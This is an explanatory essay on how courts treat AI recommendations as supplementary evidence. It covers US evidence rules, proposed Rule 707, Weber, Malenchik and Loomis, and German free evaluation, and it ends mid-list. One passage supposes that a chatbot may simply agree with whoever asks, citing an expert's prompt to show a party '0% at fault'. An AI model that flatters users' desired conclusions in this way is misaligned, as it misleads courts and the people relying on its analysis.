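# AI Recommendations as Supplementary Evidence in Court

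## What an AI recommendation is and how it reaches a court

In court, an AI recommendation is the output of an automated system that suggests a finding, prediction or decision to the people ruling on a case. It can be a number, the name of a person identified by their face in a video, or a few paragraphs of prose. The usual proposal is for the court to treat the recommendation as supplementary evidence, which it considers alongside everything else and does not treat as decisive on its own. A person still evaluates all the evidence.

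The proposal seems easy to accept because judges already hear from experts whose work they could not repeat. Its success depends partly on the law of evidence and partly on how people respond to an AI's recommendation.

### Three examples

At a bail hearing, a judge decides whether an arrested person goes home before trial. In parts of the United States, the judge has a score from a risk assessment tool, a statistical instrument that estimates the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. The tool's raw output is a probability, say 65%, which someone has to turn into a label such as "high risk". *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on these tools, points out that where to draw the line for each label is a value judgment, not a statistical one. Someone other than the judge makes that judgment before the judge reads the label.

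A facial-recognition match is a different sort of suggestion, in which software compares a face from a camera with stored photographs and proposes an identity. *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?* (Gless, Lederer and Weigend, 2024) groups such software with devices that evaluate data rather than only record it. A car's log of its own speed is only a record, so it is not an AI recommendation in the sense used here. The same car's drowsiness alert is one, because the system concludes that the driver is drowsy from lane departures, steering, eyelid movements and similar signs. In a Swiss case that the press reported in 2016, such alerts supported the accusation that a politician had injured someone by driving while unfit. The politician accepted a penalty order from the prosecutor, so the alerts were never tested at trial.

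The newest example is an answer from a language model, a system that generates text in reply to a question. A judge might paste in two witness statements and ask whether they can both be true. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), which compares courts in Brazil, China and the United States, lists finding inconsistencies in testimony among judges' private uses of AI.

### Three routes into court

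A party may offer the recommendation as evidence. For example, a prosecutor can present the facial match as an exhibit or through a witness, and the defence can object to it. The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments to the federal evidence rules, is considering evidence offered this way. Its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) describes the problem as machine-generated evidence that would fall under Rule 702, the reliability test for expert opinion, if a human expert offered it. The committee rightly treats deepfakes as a separate problem. A forged video is also AI output, but it makes no recommendation, and the question is whether it is genuine. The committee has drafted a new Rule 707 for machine output, but according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), it revised the draft in May 2026 and kept it back for further study.

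An official report may also contain the recommendation. Before a sentencing, a probation officer typically writes a presentence report on the offender's history and circumstances, which can include a risk score. Under Rule 1101(d), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, the federal evidence rules do not apply to sentencing, bail, or the granting and revoking of probation, except for the rules on privilege, which protect confidential communications. States can have the same exception, and the UNC School of Government's *Applicability of Rules* gives North Carolina's. The risk score, the most studied AI recommendation, therefore reaches many American judges without having to meet the evidence rules that would apply to a party's exhibit. The best-known challenge to a risk score, the *Loomis* case over the use of a COMPAS score at sentencing,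 rested on the constitutional right to due process.

A judge may also question an AI system directly. No party has then offered the answer and no report contains it, and the parties may never learn of it unless the judge mentions it. The EU AI Act, which is product regulation, treats as high-risk any system that helps judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law. That classification brings duties of record-keeping, risk management and human oversight (Gless, 2026, *European Approaches to AI-Generated Evidence in Criminal Proceedings*). But European legislation does not specifically regulate the use of AI output as proof, which remains a matter for each country.

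For some purposes, how an AI recommendation reaches a court matters more than the technology that produced it. A defendant's chance to answer the same facial match would be very different depending on whether a prosecutor offered it as an exhibit or the judge ran the search.

### What the law of evidence asks

Evidence must be relevant and admissible before it reaches the trier of fact, the jury or judge who decides what happened. The standard for relevance is low. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence (as published by the U.S. House of Representatives), evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable.

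The judge decides whether an item is admissible, meaning whether the court may consider it at all, and can exclude even relevant evidence. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude an item whose value as proof is substantially outweighed by dangers such as unfair prejudice or misleading the jury. Gless and colleagues suggest that automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without adequately checking it, could count as such a danger.

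The weight of admitted evidence is how much it should affect the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* uses blood types to illustrate the difference between relevance and weight. If the blood at the scene matches the accused's type, and half of the possible suspects share that type, the match is relevant but weak evidence. If only a quarter of them share it, the match is equally relevant in law but carries more weight. A trier of fact may give admitted evidence almost no weight, and under Rule 104(e) the parties may still introduce evidence about how much it deserves.

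Calling evidence "supplementary" describes how much weight it should get, but American evidence law has no general category of evidence admitted on the condition that nobody relies on it too heavily. The closest equivalent is Rule 105, under which the judge, on request, restricts evidence to its proper purpose and instructs the jury accordingly. This limits what the jury may use the evidence to prove, but doesn't control how strongly the evidence influences them.

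The burden of proof includes the duty to produce evidence on a point and the duty to persuade the trier of fact of it. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must persuade beyond reasonable doubt. The distinction matters for AI recommendations because a court that hears evidence of a match can slip into expecting the defendant to explain it away. If the defendant loses for failing to disprove the match, the recommendation is no longer supplementary, even if the court calls it that.

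Of the familiar kinds of evidence, expert opinion is the most similar to an AI recommendation, because both supply a conclusion. Ordinary witnesses mostly report what they saw or heard, while experts may give opinions on matters that the trier of fact cannot assess unaided. But an expert can answer questions in the witness box. *When Machines Become Witnesses*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, observes that an algorithm cannot be cross-examined in that way, and manufacturers often keep the code secret.

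### Screening at the door, or explaining afterwards

Legal systems differ in where they place their main check on evidence. The United States puts much of its effort into keeping doubtful evidence away from the trier of fact. According to one historical account, such exclusionary rules developed because untrained jurors might give some kinds of evidence too much credit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports both this account and doubts about it.

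That rationale is harder to apply when a judge sits alone. American evidence rules apply to such trials almost as they do to jury trials, but the judge has to look at evidence in order to exclude it, and can hardly be expected to forget it afterwards. One response is to admit everything and trust the judge's professional judgment. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has objected that judges may share jurors' weaknesses and overestimate their own immunity to them. The concern applies to an AI's risk score or proposed ruling, because a judge who excludes it has already read it and may still be influenced by it.

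Germany relies more on free evaluation, under which the court forms its conviction from all the evidence, without fixed rules about how much weight each item carries. Ambos (2023), in *«Intime conviction» in Germany*, traces the idea to a revolt against an older system in which formal rules prescribed what amounted to proof. One imperial German code, for example, required two witnesses to convict. Revolutionary France gave its new juries full discretion in 1791, and Prussia adopted free evaluation as its general rule in 1846.

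Free evaluation has its own limits. In German criminal procedure, as Gless and colleagues describe it, trial evidence must take one of four forms: witness testimony, expert testimony, documents, or objects that the court inspects. Only a human can be a witness, so the output of a complex system will most naturally be presented by an expert, whom the court must appoint when the judges lack the knowledge to evaluate the evidence. The judges may then rely on findings they cannot verify, provided the expert's principles are generally accepted in the field. Above all, the judges, unlike American jurors, must explain in writing which evidence convinced them and why. An appeal court will reverse a judgment whose factual basis is contradictory or poorly explained.

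The contrast is easy to exaggerate. Kunert already called the standard formula about the two traditions a cliché in *Some Observations on the Origin and Structure of Evidence Rules*. A check at the end does not guarantee truth either. *Standards and Methods of Proof* (2025) points out that free proof widens the range of evidence without ensuring accuracy, so the real problem is how courts justify their factual conclusions. Still, the difference affects what to ask about an AI recommendation. In an American jury trial, much depends on whether the recommendation is admitted, while in a German court more depends on whether the judges can explain in their written judgment what part it played in their decision.

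### Scoring tools and language models

People call both a bail score and a chatbot's answer "AI", but the systems that produce them have little in common. Most risk assessment tools in use rely on old-fashioned statistics. The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, uses nine factors. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, its designers appear to have estimated the weights by logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The vendor of COMPAS, a commercial tool, publishes limited documentation, but attempts to reconstruct the tool suggest that it uses something close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world tool in this field built on advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

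The tool's prediction can be written as *f*(*X*), where *X* is a short list of recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history, and *f* is a fixed formula, so the same facts produce the same score. Where the formula is public, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and may find, for example, that an old conviction was entered twice.

With a language model, neither the input nor the output is fixed in this way. The input is whatever text the user supplies, including any slant in the question. The output is sampled from a probability distribution, so identical prompts can yield different answers, as Ferrari and colleagues explain. Language models can also produce plausible but false statements. Unlike scoring tools, however, they can respond to open questions, read long documents and give reasons.

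Written reasons give a judge something to examine and dispute, which a score alone does not. If the AI cites page 40 of a transcript, for example, the judge can check that page. But a fluent explanation may also persuade a judge when a number would not, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the answer.

Most of the evidence about judges concerns scoring tools, because researchers can check a score's prediction against whether a released defendant returns to court. No comparable later event reveals whether a disputed conversation took place. The studies that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review are also overwhelmingly American. Their findings about judges and scores apply to judges and language models only by analogy, and agreeing with a paragraph may be quite a different habit from agreeing with a number.

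### The argument for admission

The simplest case for admitting AI recommendations goes back to Jeremy Bentham, who held that courts should exclude no relevant evidence unless it is superfluous or would cause too much delay, expense or vexation. On this view, the judge should see any recommendation with some predictive value and can always discount it. Bentham's critics reply that he undervalued fair procedure and trusted officials too much. Schauer adds that a flat rule against a generally unreliable class of evidence might produce fewer mistakes overall than case-by-case judgment, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this rests on a large, poorly tested assumption about what such rules achieve.

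Supplementary admission promises more than Bentham did, since it includes a claim about how the human will behave afterwards. Written out, it needs six premises:

1. The output is reliable enough, in cases like the one at hand, to be worth hearing.
2. It can inform the decision without deciding it.
3. The parties can contest it.
4. The judge can weigh it properly.
5. The judge's own assessment stays independent of it.
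6. Decisions are no worse with it than they would be without it.

Reliability gets most of the public attention, but it matters less to the argument than one might expect. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate how well a tool predicts, how it compares with unaided judges, and what happens when judges receive its output as advice. They stress that answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A tool can outperform judges on its own and still fail to improve their decisions, for instance because they ignore it or depart from it in the wrong cases.

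A judge can give an AI recommendation the right weight and still fail to assess the other evidence independently of it. For example, a judge might give a "high risk" label exactly the weight it deserves, but also find the defendant's remorse less convincing after seeing the label. The judge has then counted the score twice. A human mainly contributes knowledge of facts the tool never recorded, such as remorse, along with some noise from fatigue or the defendant's manner. If the label affects how the judge interprets those facts, much of the reason for having a second opinion is lost.

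The last premise is fairly easy to meet, because the comparison is with actual judges, who make errors. But it cannot replace the premise about contesting, since a defendant who had no way to challenge the match against him has a complaint even if the match was correct.

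## Whether a party may put an AI recommendation in evidence

The argument for admitting an AI recommendation assumes that it is reliable enough to be worth hearing. American federal courts have a demanding test for reliability when a party presents an AI output through an expert, but hardly any test when the party presents the same output through a police officer who typed in a query and printed the answer. The people who draft the federal evidence rules have been studying this gap since 2023, but it remains.

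### The four requirements of Rule 702

Under Rule 702, a qualified expert may give an opinion if the party calling the expert shows the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets four requirements. It must help the trier of fact, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Judges usually assess these requirements using the factors in *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, which include whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Many courts used to leave such questions to the jury as matters of weight. According to *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), written by the federal judge who chairs the committee, this practice helped lead to a 2023 amendment that wrote the more-likely-than-not standard into the rule.

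A prosecutor who wants to use a facial-recognition match can easily show that it would help jurors, since they cannot search a database of faces themselves. Justifying the data behind the match is harder. In *Gatlin v. Welle*, summarised in the May agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a man sued after St. Louis police jailed him largely because of a mistaken match. He claimed that the officers had no training in the software and that the database consisted largely of people of color who had received traffic tickets. A federal judge allowed the claim to go ahead. Software that looks for the closest face may well find one even if the culprit is not in the database.

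Legal scholars disagree most about what makes a method reliable. Andrew Jurs and Scott DeVito, in a 2024 article excerpted in the agenda book, describe a program that learned to identify pictures of horses by spotting a copyright tag that only the horse pictures carried. They would require that a judge be able to trace how a system reached its conclusion, which would exclude most neural networks. Neal Feigenson and Brian Carney (2025) would accept independent testing instead. They borrow a question from two AI researchers: would you rather trust an untried aircraft with a detailed explanation of its safety, or a well-maintained one with 100 safe flights and no explanation? I suspect most readers would choose the second.

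But the horse program would have passed any test that used pictures from the same collection. Testing can replace an explanation only if the tests resemble the case. For a facial match, that means similar lighting, camera angles and people.

An expert can also apply a sound tool badly. In *Jackson v. NuVasive*, a Delaware patent case, a damages expert used two commercial tools that score a patent's importance. He could not explain how one calculated its scores. He understood the other, but gave equal value to its input factors, including the number of inventors named on the patent, without any reason for doing so. The court excluded his testimony in 2025.

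Language models raise a further difficulty because they can give different answers to the same question. The New York City Bar Association asked the committee whether courts would treat such output as inherently unreliable or tolerate some variation. Vendors also update their models, so a validation study of one version may be weak evidence about the next. Robert Thies, a lawyer who commented on the federal proposal, wanted parties to identify the version, settings and input, and to say who ran the system and when.

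### When no witness can explain the tool

All of this assumes there is an expert to examine. Furman gives the example of a facial match that reaches the jury through someone who ran the search but cannot explain the software. That witness claims no expertise, so Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

The party must still authenticate the output, that is, show that it is what the party says it is. Under Rule 901(b)(9), one way is to show that the process "produces an accurate result". The party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find this, which is less than proving that the process is reliable. A written certificate can be enough under Rule 902(13), but it establishes only that the output came from the computer.

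*United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail, shows how little a court may require. A woman posted an Apple AirTag, a tracking device, to her own address and traced it to the defendant's home. She could not explain how the device worked, but she had earlier posted a test item to her brother, and it had arrived. The appeals court found that sufficient. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals as its reporter, treats the case as a warning. The warning is fairly mild, since an AirTag reports a location and a successful trial is some evidence that it works. One successful trial of facial-recognition software would be much less informative, because it would not show how often the software picks the wrong stranger out of thousands.

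Rule 403 lets judges exclude evidence whose dangers substantially outweigh its value as proof. In his memo for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, Capra argues that it is the wrong tool for keeping out unreliable evidence. Several appeals courts have held that a judge must assess an item's value on the assumption that the jury believes it. An unreliable match would then count as very strong proof, because a correct match would identify the culprit. Capra also reads the rule's "prejudice" and "confusion" as not covering the mistake of thinking unreliable evidence is reliable. If he is right, it will be hard to use Rule 403 against automation bias in the way Gless and colleagues suggested.

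The Department of Justice maintains that the existing rules are adequate, and *United States v. Gogic* supports that view. Prosecutors in that case offered spreadsheets of intercepted messages with only a generic certificate, and disclaimed any technical knowledge of how European police had captured and decrypted the messages. The defence's experts thought that AI had probably helped to create the spreadsheets. The judge refused to admit them without a further showing of accuracy. Capra replies that the judge may have stretched an authenticity rule to test reliability, and that another judge might not do the same.

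### Proposed Rule 707

The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft of a new rule, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the timeline in the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The draft came out that August. It would apply Rule 702's four requirements to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if Rule 702 would have applied to the same statement from a witness. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as a mercury thermometer.

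Of the 59 public comments that addressed the rule, three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. The most common complaint was that the rule was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that "machine-generated evidence", taken literally, includes a computer printout. Others worried about emails and faxes. Capra replied that the rule would cover only output that would count as expert opinion if it came from a person, which excludes faxes. That answers the literal objection but leaves courts to decide which outputs resemble opinions. The New York City Bar Association offered a more useful distinction between machines that measure and machines that draw inferences.

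Commenters also disagreed about whether the problem exists yet. Among those who addressed timing, 24 wanted a rule now and 12 thought it premature. Some civil lawyers had never seen AI evidence offered without an expert. In criminal cases, views depended partly on which side has to answer such evidence. The Justice Department saw no demonstrated need for a rule. Nicole Owens, a public defender, testified that prosecutors increasingly introduce AI outputs through officers and case agents who cannot explain the analysis behind them.

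Two groups raised a more basic objection to the link with Rule 702. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, argued that experts and machines are trustworthy for different reasons, and that the quality of training data has no counterpart in the rule. The Washington Legal Foundation wanted a higher standard than Rule 702's for machine output, because nobody can cross-examine it. Capra thinks the existing test is flexible enough to deal with bad training data. Separate standards would also be odd, because courts would apply one test to a program when an expert relied on it and another when a police officer did.

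Many critics feared that the draft would encourage parties not to call their experts to testify. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said that it "incentivizes the removal of experts from the trial process altogether". Andrea Roth, the law professor who first suggested the rule, replied that parties can already offer machine conclusions without an expert, and that the draft would make this harder. Her description of the law seems right, but a party with a good validation study might still have submitted the study to avoid having its expert questioned.

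### The redraft and the October symposium

At its May 2026 meeting, the committee settled on a different draft, which replaced "machine-generated evidence" with "artificial intelligence". The draft uses a definition from a 2020 statute that covers systems able to make "predictions, recommendations or decisions". The rule would therefore expressly cover AI recommendations, but only at trial. It would still not cover risk scores at sentencing.

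Under the redraft, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate. The party would have to give reasonable notice so that the other side could prepare. The redraft also replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts beyond reasonable dispute.

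The accompanying note lists matters for judges to consider. Two closely follow Roth's suggestions: whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system, and whether the opponent has received enough information about how it works. If nobody can explain the process, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless an expert can show how developers trained the system and that it rarely errs. The committee has in effect favored testing over explanation, while making it harder to get output admitted through testing.

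The note acknowledges one remaining weakness, that the expert who persuades the judge before trial need not appear before the jury. The opponent could attack the output with reports, rival experts or inconsistent earlier results, but could not cross-examine it. The note recommends that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asked the committee to examine whether such evidence can be meaningfully tested at trial at all. If jurors are to treat a recommendation as one input among several, being able to challenge it at trial matters as much as the admissibility test.

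The committee did not put the redraft out for comment, deciding to consult technical experts first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was now more than three years from taking effect. At the consultation in Boston on October 15, panelists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from "ordinary uses of software", according to *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) by the law firm Baker Botts. The statutory definition is little help here, because a nine-factor bail checklist running on an office computer also makes predictions. On November 3, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

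### Expert opinion, machine testimony or hearsay

The question is difficult partly because lawyers disagree about what kind of evidence a machine's conclusion is. Two examples help to distinguish their positions. A detective might give a chatbot the case file and testify that it named the defendant, or a prosecutor might offer a facial match from software with a known error rate on similar images.

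If courts treated the chatbot's accusation as expert opinion, they would almost certainly exclude it, because nobody has measured how often a chatbot names the right culprit from a case file. They could admit the facial match if the prosecutor proved the software's error rate and showed that the operator had used it properly. This approach has the advantage of being familiar, because judges already apply Rule 702 to experts who rely on AI. Its main drawback is that the test only settles admissibility, so it gives the jury little help in deciding how far to trust a conclusion that did not come from a witness.

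In *Machine Testimony*, Roth argues that courts have forced machine output into existing categories, treating it as hearsay, a physical object or a human expert's method, and that none of these equips jurors to judge whether the machine is credible. In *How Machines Reveal the Gaps in Evidence Law*, she extends the argument to other sources whose flaws cross-examination cannot expose, including animals and absent human speakers. She proposes instead safeguards designed for machines, such as access to the system before trial, ways to impeach its output and, in some cases, a requirement of corroboration.

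Roth would still require both examples to pass a reliability test, which is why she supports Rule 707. The chatbot would fail it. The facial match could be admitted, but the defence should be able to run the software on other photographs and tell the jury the results. This takes money and the vendor's cooperation, and many defendants have neither, so a right to test proprietary software would be of little use to them.

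Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). The hearsay rule generally bars witnesses from repeating what another person said outside court to prove that it was true. Under Bellin's proposal, the detective could not repeat the chatbot's accusation, just as he could not repeat a neighbour's. The rule's many exceptions would also apply, and Bellin considers them surprisingly well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad.

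The committee thinks hearsay is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But the hearsay rule still applies to the statements of a dead witness, who can't be cross-examined either. A bigger problem is that most of the exceptions to the rule assume a human speaker, as a student-facing blog at Pace Haub Law points out. The exception for excited utterances, for instance, rests on the idea that a startled person has no time to invent a story, which doesn't apply to software. The facial match would probably have to enter as a business record or under the residual exception for trustworthy statements. A judge applying the residual exception would be asking whether the software is reliable, which is also the starting question under Rule 702.

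Other countries face the same choice. HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) describes an article on chatbot opinions under England's hearsay statute, the Criminal Justice Act 2003. The article also draws lessons for Chinese evidence law.

Jonathan, Benjamin and Timothy Redgrave made a simpler proposal, which would bar AI output from serving as expert testimony but let experts rely on it and parties offer it as "ordinary fact evidence". Roth objected that allowing it as fact evidence could readmit most of what the ban excluded, and Capra and Furman agreed with her.

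### *Matter of Weber*

In *Matter of Weber*, decided in October 2024, a New York court closely examined an AI output in a dispute over the management of a trust. An expert for the side challenging the trustee had calculated damages and used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose chatbot, to cross-check the figures. He could not remember what he had asked it, say what sources it had used, or explain how it arrived at an answer.

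The court then tested Copilot itself, asking it on three court computers what a $250,000 investment in a particular index fund would have grown to over about 16 years. The answers were roughly $949,000, $948,000 and a little over $951,000. Anyone with the fund's published returns can work out the right answer, so three different answers suggest that Copilot was not simply doing the calculation. The answers differed by only about 0.3%, far less than in many disagreements between human valuers, but those disagreements are about matters of judgment.

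The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court, and Copilot replied that experts should always verify them. This exchange attracted attention, but it is poor evidence because a chatbot's description of its own reliability is another output of the same system. The court would hardly have admitted the figures if Copilot had said yes.

The stronger ground was that nobody had shown Copilot to be reliable, either in general or for this calculation. The court found the expert's damages figures untrustworthy. It also held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that such evidence should face a hearing under New York's test, which asks whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. A current model that runs the calculation as code would probably give the same figure every time, but the prompt would still be forgotten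 and the sources unknown.

### Whether a supplement may meet a lower standard

The expert in *Weber* used Copilot only as a cross-check, so he could have argued that its output deserved less scrutiny. That argument has some merit, because evidence does not have to prove a case by itself, and a mistake in a minor item usually does less damage than one in a central item.

*Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, a 2025 federal case, supports allowing testimony from an expert who has consulted a chatbot, but not admitting the chatbot's answer as further proof. An engineer concluded that a splitting maul, a heavy tool for splitting logs, had a defective design. After finishing his report, he asked ChatGPT, which confirmed his view. The defendant tried to exclude the engineer's opinion, but the judge refused, seeing "little risk" that ChatGPT had impaired his method. The ruling concerned the engineer's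 opinion, which rested on his own analysis and decades of experience. Nobody had shown that ChatGPT could reliably assess a maul's design.

Neither Rule 702 nor the redrafted Rule 707 lowers the standard for evidence that a party promises not to rely on. Under Rule 703, an expert may sometimes rely on inadmissible material, but as Roth told the committee, the rule is not a separate way to get that material admitted.

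The argument also has a logical flaw, because a second opinion is useful only if it would probably have been different had the first been wrong. If a chatbot tends to agree with whoever is asking, its agreement adds nothing, even as supplementary evidence. Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026) reports an extreme example from a Texas case about a fatal explosion. During pretrial questioning, an expert for the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history, which included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury found 3M 30% at fault. Anyone assessing an AI cross-check needs to see the question as well as the answer. In a Connecticut case against Shell, a magistrate judge ordered an expert's prompts disclosed for much the same reason, though the order is on hold while the district judge reviews it.

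A better version of the argument is that a party who claims less has less to prove. A prosecutor who offers a facial match only to show that the defendant cannot be ruled out can rely on weaker validation than one who claims that the defendant is the man in the video. The standard of reliability is the same, but it applies to a more modest claim. Corroboration can also sometimes help get evidence admitted. Under the residual hearsay exception, a judge deciding whether a statement is trustworthy may consider other evidence that supports it, so Bellin's approach would leave some room for supplementary evidence that could not be admitted on its own.

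### Free evaluation in Germany

Under Germany's system of free evaluation, judges deal with most of these problems when they weigh the evidence rather than when they admit it. Germany has no equivalent of a Rule 702 hearing to keep an AI output from the people who decide the facts. For a facial recognition match, a court-appointed expert would explain the software and its errors, and the judges would then decide how much weight to give the match.

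German courts can still refuse to hear evidence that is wholly unsuitable, and in 1998 the Federal Court of Justice put lie-detector tests in that category. A chatbot's opinion about who committed a crime might well belong there too.

German courts accept some machine output with very little inquiry. For an approved speed camera, a judgment generally needs to state only the measuring method and the tolerance deducted, unless something points to an error in the particular case. The courts' reason is that the procedure is standardised, so it should give the same result under the same conditions. A fixed scoring formula could meet that description, unlike a language model that gives three different answers to the same question, though consistent results can still be wrong.

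Most AI recommendations would fall between the lie detector and the speed camera. For evidence in that range, the main check is the judges' duty to justify their findings in writing. *Weber* was rather similar in practice, because a judge sitting alone heard the expert, tested the tool and gave reasons for rejecting the figures.

The American gap looks worse by comparison. When a police officer presents an AI match without an expert, its reliability becomes a question of weight, much as it would in Germany. But the jury may not have heard from anyone who understands the software, and it does not have to give reasons for its verdict.

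## The line between advising a court and deciding the case

Supporters of admission promise that an AI recommendation will inform a judge's decision without making it. Courts and legislators have tried to enforce that promise, but they disagree about what would break it. There are at least five tests for whether an input was decisive:

1. Who signs the decision? If a judge does, the recommendation was only advice.
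2. Was the recommendation the sole basis for the decision?
3. Was it the determinative factor, meaning the one that settled the question?
4. Would the outcome have been different without it?
5. Does the person deciding draw strongly on it in practice, even if free to ignore it?

A judge can pass the signature test by signing whatever the software produces, and the sole-basis test by mentioning one other consideration. The remaining tests depend on what actually influenced the decision, which is much harder to establish.

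### One factor in ten

Suppose a judge must choose between probation and prison based on ten factors, including the seriousness of the crime, the offender's record, his job and a risk score. Nine of the factors leave her undecided, but the risk score is high, so she chooses prison. She can truthfully write that the score was one factor among ten, even though she would have chosen probation without it.

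A simple voting model shows that cases decided by the score need not be rare. Suppose the score is one of ten factors, each factor gets one vote, and prison requires at least six votes. The score then changes the result whenever exactly five of the other nine factors favor prison. If each of those nine were equally likely to point either way, independently of the rest, the score would decide 126/512, or about 25%, of cases, despite having only a tenth of the votes.

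In real cases, the factors are correlated. An offender with a long record is also more likely to have failed on probation and to have a high score. Lopsided cases are therefore more common than in the model, and the true share is probably lower. But close cases are the ones where a judge most wants help.

The model shows a problem with asking only whether the outcome would have been different without the score. When the vote is six to four, the score is decisive, but so is every other factor that favored prison, because removing any one of them would also have led to probation. Nobody objects when an offender's record tips a close case, and there is no point in admitting a score that is never allowed to change an outcome. The complaint about the score therefore has to be more specific, such as that it is unreliable, that the offender could not answer it, or that the judge used it instead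 of thinking.

Now imagine a judge who always follows the score without reading the file. One day the offender is someone whom any judge would have sent to prison. The score made no difference to the outcome, but nobody assessed the case. An input is therefore best called decisive if the outcome would have been different without it, or if the judge followed it without a separate assessment. The five tests give conflicting answers about these two judges:

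| Test | Score tips a close case | Judge copies the score in an obvious case |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Advice | Advice |
| Sole basis | Advice | Decisive |
| Determinative factor | Depends on what "determinative" means | Decisive |
| Different outcome without it | Decisive | Advice |
| Strong reliance in practice | Advice, unless the judge relies on scores heavily in other cases | Decisive |

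### *Malenchik* and the length of a sentence

The Indiana Supreme Court's *Malenchik v. State* (2010) is an early defense of using scores as a supplement. Anthony Malenchik, aged 20, pleaded guilty to receiving stolen property and admitted to being a habitual offender. The probation department had assessed him with the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), which covers factors such as criminal history, work, family and companions. His score of 41 put him in the high-risk category. A separate questionnaire indicated that he probably had a substance dependence disorder. The trial judge mentioned both results and sentenced him to six years, with two suspended.

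Malenchik argued that the judge had wrongly treated the scores as an aggravating circumstance, a reason for a harsher sentence. The Supreme Court disagreed. The judge had given many other reasons: Malenchik had a long record for his age, had committed the crime while on probation, and blamed circumstances for his behavior. The scores only supplemented evidence that "independently supported the sentence imposed".

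The court then tried to separate the length of a sentence from how an offender serves it. A judge cannot treat a score as an aggravating or mitigating circumstance or use it to set the total length. One reason is that the person filling in the LSI-R has to make subjective ratings, such as rating an offender's family situation, and the judge might see the same facts differently. The tool's manual also warns that its developers never designed it to help establish a just penalty. But a judge may use the score to decide whether to suspend all or part of the sentence, what conditions to attach to probation, and whether to order treatment.

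The rule can also work against a defendant with a low score. On the same day, the court decided a companion case, excerpted in Case Clips' *J.S. v. State* (2010), in which a man complained that the trial judge had not treated his relatively low score as mitigating. Under *Malenchik*, the score could not count as a mitigating circumstance, although he could still use it to argue for a suspended sentence.

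This distinction protects offenders less than it seems to, because a score that is not allowed to affect the length of a sentence can still affect how long someone spends in prison. If two offenders each receive six years, and the judge suspends two years for one and five for the other, the first can expect to be locked up for far longer.

The case also shows how hard it is to tell what part a score played. Because the transcript lacked punctuation at a crucial point, the Indiana Supreme Court admitted that it could not tell whether the trial judge had said that the risk was high according to the tests, or that according to the tests there was a lot of work to do. It still found that the sentence was clearly based on other factors. The judge's list of reasons is good evidence that the sentence was defensible without the scores, but weaker evidence that he would have chosen it without them.

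### *Loomis* and the determinative factor

The best-known attempt to draw the line is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the shooting charges on terms that still let the judge consider them at sentencing.

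The presentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high on all three risk scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The prosecutor still urged the judge to use the scores in choosing the sentence. In ruling out probation, the judge cited the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment tools, which suggested that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The sentences added up to six years of confinement and five of supervision.

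Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. An expert testified for him that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment, and that judges did not know which state's population the tool compared offenders with. The trial judge replied that he had used COMPAS only to corroborate his view, and that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without a dissent, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

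The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, but not to use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Judges also may not treat it as the determinative factor in deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community. A judge who considers it must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must state these limits in writing and give five further cautions:

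- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
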